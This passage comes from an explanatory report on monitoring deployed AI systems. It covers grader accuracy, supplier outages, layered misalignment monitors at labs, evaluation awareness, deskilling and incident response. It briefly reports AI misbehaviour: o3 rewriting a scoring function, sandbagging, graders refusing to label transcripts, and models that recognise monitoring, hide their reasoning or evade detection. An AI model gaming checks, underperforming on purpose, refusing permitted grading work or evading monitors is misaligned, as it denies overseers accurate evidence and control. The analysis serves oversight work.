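| Email the customer | A filter looks for other customers' data |
| Refund up to €100 | Software compares the refund with the fare rules |
| Refund more than €100 | An employee approves |
| Cancel a booking | The customer confirms on a separate screen |

The log should record every attempt, including blocked ones, along with the result and the name of anyone who approved it. A rise in blocked refunds may be the earliest sign that something has changed. The agent may delegate work to other agents, so each needs its own identity in the log. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility (the ability to stop an agent while it is working) among their ten principles for managing agents.

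Human approval works only if the approver has time to think. If the company required it for every refund and had 400 a day, an employee who spent one minute on each would need almost seven hours a day, and would probably soon approve them by habit. The €100 limit keeps the number manageable but leaves small refunds to the software.

### Correcting an automated grader's count

The share of conversations that a grader flags can differ from the share that contain errors, as with the filter described earlier. The company can correct the flagged share if it knows the grader's sensitivity (the share of bad outputs flagged) and specificity (the share of good outputs left unflagged).

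Let *p* be the true share of bad outputs, *q* the share flagged, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Flags come from bad outputs that the grader catches and good outputs that it wrongly flags:

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for screening tests since the 1970s. Suppose the grader flags 3 per cent of outputs, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. The true rate of bad outputs is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.3 per cent. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, about 128 are bad. The grader flags 103 of these and 197 good outputs, so only about a third of its 300 flags are correct.

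The correction depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If specificity were 97 per cent, the same 3 per cent flag rate would imply no bad outputs, and if it were 99 per cent, 2.5 per cent of outputs would be bad. To estimate specificity, people have to read good outputs and count how many the grader flagged. With 500 good outputs, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so 97 and 99 per cent are both plausible and the company cannot tell whether the rate of bad outputs is zero or 2.5 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would require reading almost 20,000 good outputs.

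When bad outputs are rare, sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately, as described earlier for conversations, is more efficient. If people read all 300 flagged outputs and 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged ones, the estimate of 1.3 per cent has a standard error of about 0.16 points. Using the same 1,300 readings to measure specificity would give a standard error of about 0.5 points. The company can, however, apply the correction formula every day without further reading, as long as the grader's accuracy stays the same.

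That condition often fails after an update. Suppose the supplier releases a model that behaves as well as the old one but writes in a style that the grader wrongly flags more often, so that specificity drops from 98 to 97 per cent. The flag rate rises from 3 to 4 per cent, and a team that watches only this rate will conclude that the new model is a third worse. The team should measure the grader's accuracy again whenever the model, the grader or the mix of users changes. A negative result from the formula is also a sign that the accuracy figures are out of date, although it can also occur by chance.

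### How accurate the graders are

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several recent models as graders of agents' work. They used METR's MALT, a collection of agent transcripts, some of which human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. One kind of misbehaviour was reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task. For example, when OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a program for a contest, it altered the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Another kind was sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

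The strongest graders caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging, at a threshold where graders wrongly flagged 5 per cent of benign transcripts. The sandbagging figure may not hold in real use, because researchers had typically produced the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting those instructions from its recorded reasoning.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also high for a busy service. If 100 of 100,000 agent runs involve sandbagging, a grader of this quality catches 80 and wrongly flags about 5,000 others, so reviewers must read about 63 flagged transcripts for each real case. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such estimates work only when the misbehaviour is fairly common. If one run in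 ten involves misbehaviour, the grader flags 12.5 per cent of all runs, clearly more than the 5 per cent it would flag if none did. If one in a thousand does, it flags 5.08 per cent, and nobody measures false-alarm rates precisely enough to distinguish that from 5 per cent.

Graders can be biased as well as inaccurate. METR used AI models to investigate the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, because the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Such a grader will be most lenient with an agent that explains itself well. Its sensitivity will then be lower in the cases that matter most than on ordinary test cases, so the correction formula will understate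 the true rate.

Anthropic's advice on its conversation-analysis tool describes the opposite bias, in which Claude finds a problem whenever the question presumes one. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model also favours others from the same company, but the question remains open. Even without favouritism, there is some reason for concern, because Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. An operator can reduce the risk by having models from two companies grade the same sample and asking people to settle disagreements, though this will not expose errors that both models make.

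A grader may also refuse to label transcripts, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did in Hall and Thompson's test. In a live system, refusals leave gaps in the data, probably most often for the most alarming material. The operator should count refusals separately, since treating them as clean results would hide the worst cases.

### When the supplier's service changes

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers lowered the quality of Claude's answers, though customers had changed nothing and Anthropic had not intended to change the models. Anthropic later published an unusually detailed account of the faults.

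On 5 August, software began wrongly sending about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made this error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

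Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so answers to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and programmers saw obvious syntax errors in code. The other came from a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. Engineers had unknowingly masked this fault with a workaround in December 2024, and it reappeared when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. It came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

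Users began noticing worse answers in early August, but their reports conflicted because many people were unaffected. Anthropic's tests did not show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic adjustment.

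Average quality across all requests would have been a poor way to detect the fault anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the wrong servers cut the share of good answers from 90 to 70 per cent. With 0.8 per cent of requests affected, the overall share would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would take more than 200,000 graded answers. If the logs had recorded which type of server handled each request, about 20 graded answers from the wrong servers would have been enough. The clinic with the older scanner posed the same problem, but here the group to examine is a set of machines.

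Anthropic fixed or reversed the faults on its own service in September. It added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy. It asked users to keep reporting problems, which suggests it did not expect tests alone to be enough.

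A comparable case followed within months. According to the account that Willison relays, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 to shorten long waits. This was one of three changes that degraded the tool that spring, including the one already described, which kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much faster answers, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the decline, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users.

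The remaining change, made on 16 April, was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, much as in 2025. The reasoning fault had also passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the system prompt more broadly, introduce risky changes gradually and have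 more of its staff use the public version.

Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, produced better evidence than complaints. InfoQ reports that Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the tool had moved from researching code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but it describes closely matching symptoms. This approach suits deployers because they can use it without knowing the correct answers. A company can count how often its agent reads a file before editing it, or looks up a fare rule before quoting it, and compare the figures from month to month.

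A deployer can also ask its supplier for notice of changes and, where the supplier allows it, a fixed model version. A fixed version would not have prevented the 2025 faults, which were in the servers, or the 2026 faults, which were in the product around the model. Only the nightly test questions and the deployer's own logs cover the whole service.

### How laboratories watch their own agents

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents and often use them before anyone else has access. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new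 tests.

OpenAI has since built a monitoring system that looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers or users intend. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside the model as it works. Above it are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

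OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains how such a cascade works. The probes run on every token the model generates and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive investigators. These examine the agent's actions, any reasoning it has written and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

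A cascade makes it affordable to monitor everything and keeps false alarms from overwhelming staff. For example, a cascade of three layers, with hypothetical error rates, might screen a million agent sessions, 100 of which are bad.

| After this layer | Bad sessions still flagged | Good sessions still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probes (catch 95%, wrongly flag 1%) | 95 | 9,999 |
| Reviewer (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 86 | 500 |
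| Investigator (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 77 | 25 |

Staff now receive about 100 cases, three quarters of them real, instead of the 10,000 the probes alone would have sent. But each layer misses some bad sessions, and no later layer can recover those the probes missed. The table's figures also depend on the layers making unrelated mistakes. If every layer wrongly flags the same kind of innocent but strange-looking task, far more than 25 false alarms will get through.

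OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, long enough to copy or delete a database. This kind of monitoring complements checks before irreversible steps but can't replace them. It also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

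OpenAI has monitored more of its internal model use as the perceived risk has grown. It used to concentrate on what it considered its riskiest work, and did not monitor every internal use of a model with tools. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra, it required monitoring of every use with tools. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July 2026, including gaps in coverage.

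OpenAI also tests its monitoring system by running the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing samples of current internal traffic and inviting people to try to evade detection. The audits can reveal what the monitors missed, which their alerts cannot. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* raises the question of who audits an AI model that monitors another, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people may struggle to verify oversight that companies have handed to AI. For now, the most convincing answer is for people to regularly read sessions that the monitor did not flag.

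### When the model can tell that it is under observation

Good behaviour during monitoring is evidence that an agent is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy agent would probably have misbehaved under the same monitoring. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its agent is untrustworthy, meaning that it would misbehave in one task in 100 when it believes nobody is watching. The company watches 500 tasks and sees nothing wrong. If the agent never noticed it was being watched, an untrustworthy one would produce this record less than 1 per cent of the time, so the company can lower its estimate from 10 per cent to under 0.1 per cent.

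Now suppose that an untrustworthy agent recognises that it is being observed in 99 per cent of tasks and behaves well in those. Only about five of the 500 tasks are then a real test, so the company's estimate should fall only from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. More tasks of the same kind would lower it very slowly, and if the agent always recognises that it is being observed, the estimate should not fall at all.

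This is a practical concern with current models. GPT-5.2 correctly labelled nearly all conventional tests when Williams and colleagues asked it to. The AI policy publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra can tell when it is being evaluated or monitored, and that it mentioned evaluation in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Such mentions are an uncertain measure because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

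If an agent in live use behaves well because it expects someone to check its actions, users still benefit. But this benefit is limited to monitored sessions. Good behaviour in those sessions is weak evidence of how the same agent would behave in unmonitored ones, so gaps in coverage matter more for a model that can find them. The agent might also respond to monitoring by hiding its misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

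Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the best ways to detect such concealment, because models have often stated their intentions while working through a task. Transformer reports that Astra relies less on written reasoning than earlier models. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the publication that the ability to monitor reasoning "has no good substitute now". Developers can damage this ability by penalising suspicious reasoning during training, since the model may learn to leave out the incriminating thought and misbehave anyway. A company that wants to keep using its monitor's findings as evidence therefore has to be careful about also using the monitor to train the model.

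OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but the count would also fall if Astra recognised the simulation more often than Sol did, or if Astra wrote down less of its reasoning and the monitor therefore caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. For example, if the monitor raised few false alarms and caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of Astra's, flags would roughly halve even if both models misbehaved equally often.

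To rule this out, a company would have to measure the monitor's sensitivity separately for each model, for instance by inserting known violations into transcripts written in that model's style. It can also use evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unaware of the monitoring, such as server records of which files an agent opened. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and discusses where each falls short. Combining these methods helps most when their weaknesses differ, since a model could pass both the tests and the audits because it recognises them.

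## Checking that a system is still useful to the people who use it

A system can give consistently correct answers and still be worth nothing to the organisation that runs it. Staff may ignore it. Its output may repeat what they already know, as when a sepsis alert goes off after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. It may save work in one department but create it in another, or cost more to run and check than it saves.

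*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, although the model alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more accurate one would not help doctors who do not adopt its answers. AI helped more in a Swedish breast screening trial with almost 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44 per cent.

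The same product can also be useful in one place and not in another. Some hospitals use AI during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to mark possible polyps on the screen. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which one such device, GI Genius, helped doctors of every skill level find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. But when Stanford tried GI Genius for three months, its doctors found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of patients with the device and 41.8 per cent without it. The Stanford unit stopped using it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

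*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that devices for finding polyps lead doctors to remove about 11 to 39 per cent more harmless ones, which adds laboratory work and creates some risk for patients. No randomised trial has yet shown that the devices reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### What to measure

Jönsson and colleagues advise teams to treat a system's expected value as a hypothesis. The team names the intended outcome, measurable early signs of it, the safety and legal limits that must hold, and a threshold for moving from trial to full use. The threshold is provisional because only real use can confirm the value, so the team must keep checking after launch. Six measures cover most of what an operator needs.

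| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of suitable cases in which people consult the system | People may open a tool and disregard its answer |
| Overrides | How often staff reject its advice, and who was right | Few overrides may mean good advice or inattentive staff |
| Time to act | Minutes from an alert to the first response | An approval after one second suggests that nobody read the case |
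| Outcomes | Results for patients, borrowers or customers, against a comparison group | Other changes may have caused the difference |
| Full cost | Fees, staff time, training, errors and monitoring | Some costs fall on another department's budget |
| Who gains | The other five measures for each affected group | A good average can hide people who lose |

### One month's costs and benefits

Suppose the travel company's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month, and a call to an employee costs the company €4. The dashboard shows that 12,000 conversations ended without an employee, which would save €48,000 if each one replaced a call. But 3,000 of those customers phoned within a week about the same problem, and another 2,000 would have found the answer on the website, so the assistant avoided 7,000 calls and saved €28,000.

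| Item (invented figures) | Calculation | € a month |
|---|---|---|
| Calls avoided | 7,000 × €4 | +28,000 |
| Model and hosting fees | | −5,000 |
| Staff time to update fare rules and prompts | | −4,000 |
| Serious errors | 1.3% of 20,000 × €25 | −6,500 |
| Monitoring | | −5,000 |
| **Net benefit** | | **+7,500** |

The monitoring figure includes €1,950 for people to read 1,300 conversations, at three minutes each and €30 an hour. Nightly tests and the automated grader cost €1,050, and an engineer's time investigating alerts costs €2,000.

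The assistant pays for itself if it avoids at least 5,125 calls, so the result depends on how accurate the estimate of 7,000 is. The phone records show who called back, but not who would have called without the assistant. The company can estimate how many calls the assistant prevents by hiding it from a random tenth of visitors and comparing how often the two groups phone, much as a hospital can withhold some alerts. If the net benefit turns negative and stays negative, the company has a reason to repair or retire the assistant.

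Without monitoring, the net benefit would appear to rise to €12,500 a month. But a fault might double the error rate unnoticed, which would cost €6,500 a month. On these figures, monitoring pays for itself only if such a fault would otherwise last more than nine months of the year, or if monitoring prevents something far more expensive, such as a lawsuit. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. The travel company could reasonably read fewer conversations in quiet months and more after each update.

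The calculation also omits losses to people outside the company. If the 3,000 customers who had to phone anyway first spent five minutes each with the assistant, they lost 250 hours in total, which the company's accounts don't record.

### The AI tutor that students seldom used

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that benefit depends on use. It reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Khanmigo works alongside the exercises of the education non-profit Khan Academy and asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.

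In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used it in their existing daily remedial sessions, which lasted 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in most schools included some practice software without an AI tutor. The usual obstacles to use were absent because the software was free, the sessions were compulsory and a teacher was present.

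Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Their mathematics scores rose by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term more than the other students' scores, or about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The estimated gain was 0.02 standard deviations in the first year, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.08 in the second. The difference between the two years could also be due to chance.

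These gains resemble what Khan Academy achieves without AI. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on the platform without the AI tutor found gains of 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that practised most efficiently.

The tutor may have added little because students did not use it much. In records from 563 students in the second year, 96 per cent sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many of the messages also had little content.

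| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on the exercise page, but this did not detectably change how often students wrote to it. Use has also been low outside Tennessee. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the programme expected two 30-minute sessions.

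The trial tested the whole package, so it cannot show that the tutor contributed nothing. The package may still be good value, because it costs only about $15 per student per year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a higher estimate of the gain, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the implied effect of a full year's participation. That estimate comes from the second year, when results were better. It may also be too high, because it is based on the assumption that students who left the remedial sessions gained nothing from their earlier practice. A school deciding whether to pay for Khanmigo, the AI tutor, needs a comparison of Khan Academy with and without it.

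### Over-reliance and alert fatigue

People can also rely on a system too much, accepting its advice even when it is wrong. This is called over-reliance or automation bias. Sánchez cites experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another experiment, wrong advice from a model misled doctors despite their training in AI. Sánchez warns that these studies are small or artificial and cannot establish how large the effect is in practice.

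The override rate alone is not enough to detect over-reliance. Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and loan officers overrule 50. If 40 of the overruled recommendations were wrong, the officers correct 40 errors and introduce 10, leaving 70 errors in total. If only 5 were wrong, they correct 5 and introduce 45, leaving 140, which is more than the model's 100. The override rate is 5 per cent in both cases, so the bank has to check a sample of decisions to find out who was right.

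Managers should be careful about how they use records of staff overruling an AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that staff who overrule an AI may later have to defend the decision, so agreeing with the AI can seem safer. Using the records to assign blame would add to this pressure.

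Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many alerts that they stop responding to them. The first Epic sepsis model would have raised about seven false alarms for each case it caught, and staff who receive that many soon learn that most alerts are wrong. A hospital can detect fatigue by tracking how quickly staff respond to alerts that turn out to be real. If the median response time rises from 10 to 25 minutes while the model's accuracy and the ward's workload stay the same, fatigue is a likely cause.

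### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

If people lose the ability to work without a system, they will do worse when it fails and be less able to notice its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI that marks polyps in late 2021. The clinics then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

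The study covered 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies, compared with 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without it in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

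The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill within three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that nobody reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The fall was also largest at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

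A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
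|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, their unaided performance was about the same before and after they had it. The Norwegian trial is larger and its comparison was planned in advance, so it weakens the case that AI quickly erodes skill. It does not rule out a small loss, or a loss limited to polyps under 5 millimetres, which were not counted.

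A loss of skill could also distort the measurement of benefit, as the Polish figures show. Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. Comparing only the two later rates makes the AI appear to help, although both are lower than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason, though Zhou replies that this can't be known without examining the design of each trial. A hospital that withholds alerts at random could make the same mistake if its staff have come to depend on them, so it needs a record of how well staff performed before the system was introduced.

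In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool does a task reliably, doctors may practise it less and focus on other tasks. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool breaks down or gives misleading results. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for better trials.

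### When a measure becomes a target

Participants in NIST's workshops named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to monitoring. The law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. For example, user ratings may be a fair guide to quality while nothing depends on them, because customers generally prefer correct and helpful answers. But once a team's bonus depends on ratings, the team has a reason to adopt anything that raises them.

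Suppose the travel company tests two versions of its assistant on customers who are not entitled to a refund. The first honestly tells them so, and 50 per cent give it a good rating. The second suggests that a refund is likely, and 80 per cent give it a good rating. If the company chooses by ratings, it will pick the second version, and customers will complain weeks later when they don't receive a refund. OpenAI had a similar problem with its sycophantic update of April 2025. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had helped to weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

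Engagement, meaning how much people use a product, is no safer as a target. A customer may send more messages because the assistant is helpful or because it misunderstood the earlier ones. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in which human tutors encouraged children to use a literacy platform more. Use rose but achievement did not. They also cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. A school that compared the two versions by the number of problems solved could easily have chosen the one that lowered exam results.

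The travel company can make ratings harder to exploit by pairing them with a measure that rises when the assistant misleads people, such as the number of repeat calls. Someone whose pay does not depend on the result should also compare a random sample of highly rated conversations with what happened afterwards. This takes more effort than reading a dashboard. Rao and colleagues report that participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be.

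### What NIST found missing

Rao and colleagues identified a wider range of problems in monitoring human factors than in any other category. Participants said the field pays too little attention to how people and AI systems change each other over time. One asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way users change their behaviour because they use a system. Others wanted to know what kinds of people use a system, since a chatbot that children use carries different risks from one that doctors use. Operators need to learn this without identifying anyone. Participants also asked how to detect manipulative features such as sycophancy, and thought organisations should learn more from the usage data they already collect.

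Measures of wider benefit are even less developed. Participants asked how to define impact at all, and how to tell whether some groups suffer more harm than others. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes assessments of AI's effect on well-being as relatively new and finds that little is known about how organisations could use them. Operators can also track computing costs much more easily than the indirect costs of human labour.

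## From an alert to a correction, a pause or retirement

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the rules leave much of the response to the people who build and run the system. US and EU regulators require manufacturers of medical AI to control changes to their models, according to *AEGIS*, a scheme for managing such updates (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). The regulators do not specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, which returns a live system to an earlier version.

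### One alert from start to finish

In an invented example, a hospital's X-ray model reads 1,000 images a month from a clinic with an older scanner. Radiologists check a third of them, and doctors at the clinic act on the rest without a second reading. On Monday 16 March the CUSUM chart for the clinic crosses its threshold.

The analyst on duty first confirms that the alert is real. Faulty records, or a new radiologist who labels images more strictly, can make a sound model look faulty. After ruling these out, the analyst asks radiologists to label 84 images that the chart did not cover, because the cases that set off an alarm tend to exaggerate the problem. By the afternoon, they have found 17 model errors, when about 8 would be normal.

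A senior radiologist reads those 17 images to judge how serious the problem is. Five show abnormalities that the model missed, and the clinic has told those patients they are well. That is serious enough to act on before anyone knows the cause, so the radiologist on duty switches the model off for the clinic, and people read all of the clinic's 33 or so images a day. The main hospital, whose own chart looks normal, keeps using the model.

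The logs show that errors rose on 4 March, when a technician updated the scanner's software and the images became darker. The hospital can use this date to find everyone affected. About 400 patients had X-rays at the clinic in those 12 days, and radiologists now read the 180 or so images that nobody has checked.

The scanner update also closed a security hole, so the hospital cannot simply undo it. The model's provider adds a step that restores the old contrast. A tester who did not work on the correction tests it on clinic images from before and after 4 March, and on images from the main hospital in case it does harm there. The head of radiology approves the release on condition that radiologists also read every clinic image for the first two weeks. The system's owner then records the events and decisions, adds the dark images to the permanent tests, and checks whether the hospital has to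 notify an authority.

| Step | Who decides | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Analyst on duty | To open the logs and request urgent labels |
| Judge severity | Senior radiologist | To see patient records and declare an incident |
| Limit harm | Radiologist on duty | To switch off the model at one site without asking a manager |
| Find the cause | Hospital engineers and the provider | To see each other's records of recent changes |
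| Correct | Provider for the model, hospital for the scanner | To change the product or equipment |
| Retest | Independent tester | To refuse the correction |
| Release | Head of radiology | To accept the remaining risk to patients |
| Record | Named owner of the system | To close the case or demand more work |

Stopping the model takes less authority here than restarting it, because a needless stop only means some extra reading, while a late one may harm a patient. Few of the people in the table are AI specialists. Jönsson and colleagues likewise assign operational duties to business owners, domain experts and legal officers, as well as engineers. The hospital depends on the provider to make the correction, so its contract should state how quickly the provider must respond.

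### Setting thresholds before they are needed

Thresholds are best set before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to keep a popular system running. The choice depends on the consequences of false alarms and of delay. On the X-ray model's chart, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 cuts false alarms from one in about 5,000 labelled cases to one in 13,600, but detecting a fall to 85 per cent accuracy then takes about 340 cases instead of 260. Suppose a real fault of this size occurs once in 20,000 labelled cases and radiologists label a third of all images.

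| | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per real fault | 4 | 1.5 |
| Images processed before detection | 780 | 1,020 |
| Extra errors before detection | 39 | 51 |

For each real fault, the higher threshold avoids 2.5 false alarms but allows 12 more errors. If investigating a false alarm costs €1,000, the higher threshold is cheaper only when an average error costs less than about €210. A missed tumour costs far more, so the hospital should choose a threshold of 4. It might choose 5 for a model that only sorts images into folders.

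The hospital can use similar reasoning to decide whether to pause the model while it checks an alert. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *D* the harm a pause would prevent if the alert is real, and *C* the harm the pause itself would cause. Pausing is worthwhile if *p* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose the check takes two days and extra reading at the clinic would cost €800. A real fault that lowers accuracy by nine percentage points would add about six errors in 66 images, or €6,000 at €1,000 per error. The hospital should therefore pause if *p*, the probability that the fault is real, exceeds 13 per cent (€800 ÷ €6,000). With four false alarms for every real fault, *p* is 20 per cent, so the hospital should pause even though the alert is probably false.

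By contrast, if the travel company suspects that its assistant's serious errors have doubled, it should keep the assistant running while it investigates, even if it is sure that the fault is real. On the earlier figures, a two-day pause would prevent €870 worth of errors but bring back €1,870 worth of calls.

These calculations work badly for rare disasters, because nobody knows their probability, and for deaths, because many people would refuse to put a price on them. An operator can set absolute limits for such cases, and the law sometimes requires operators to suspend a system whatever the cost.

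### When each response is wrong

| Response | Works best when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| People review every case | Cases are few and errors are visible | Reviewers are rushed or cannot see the error |
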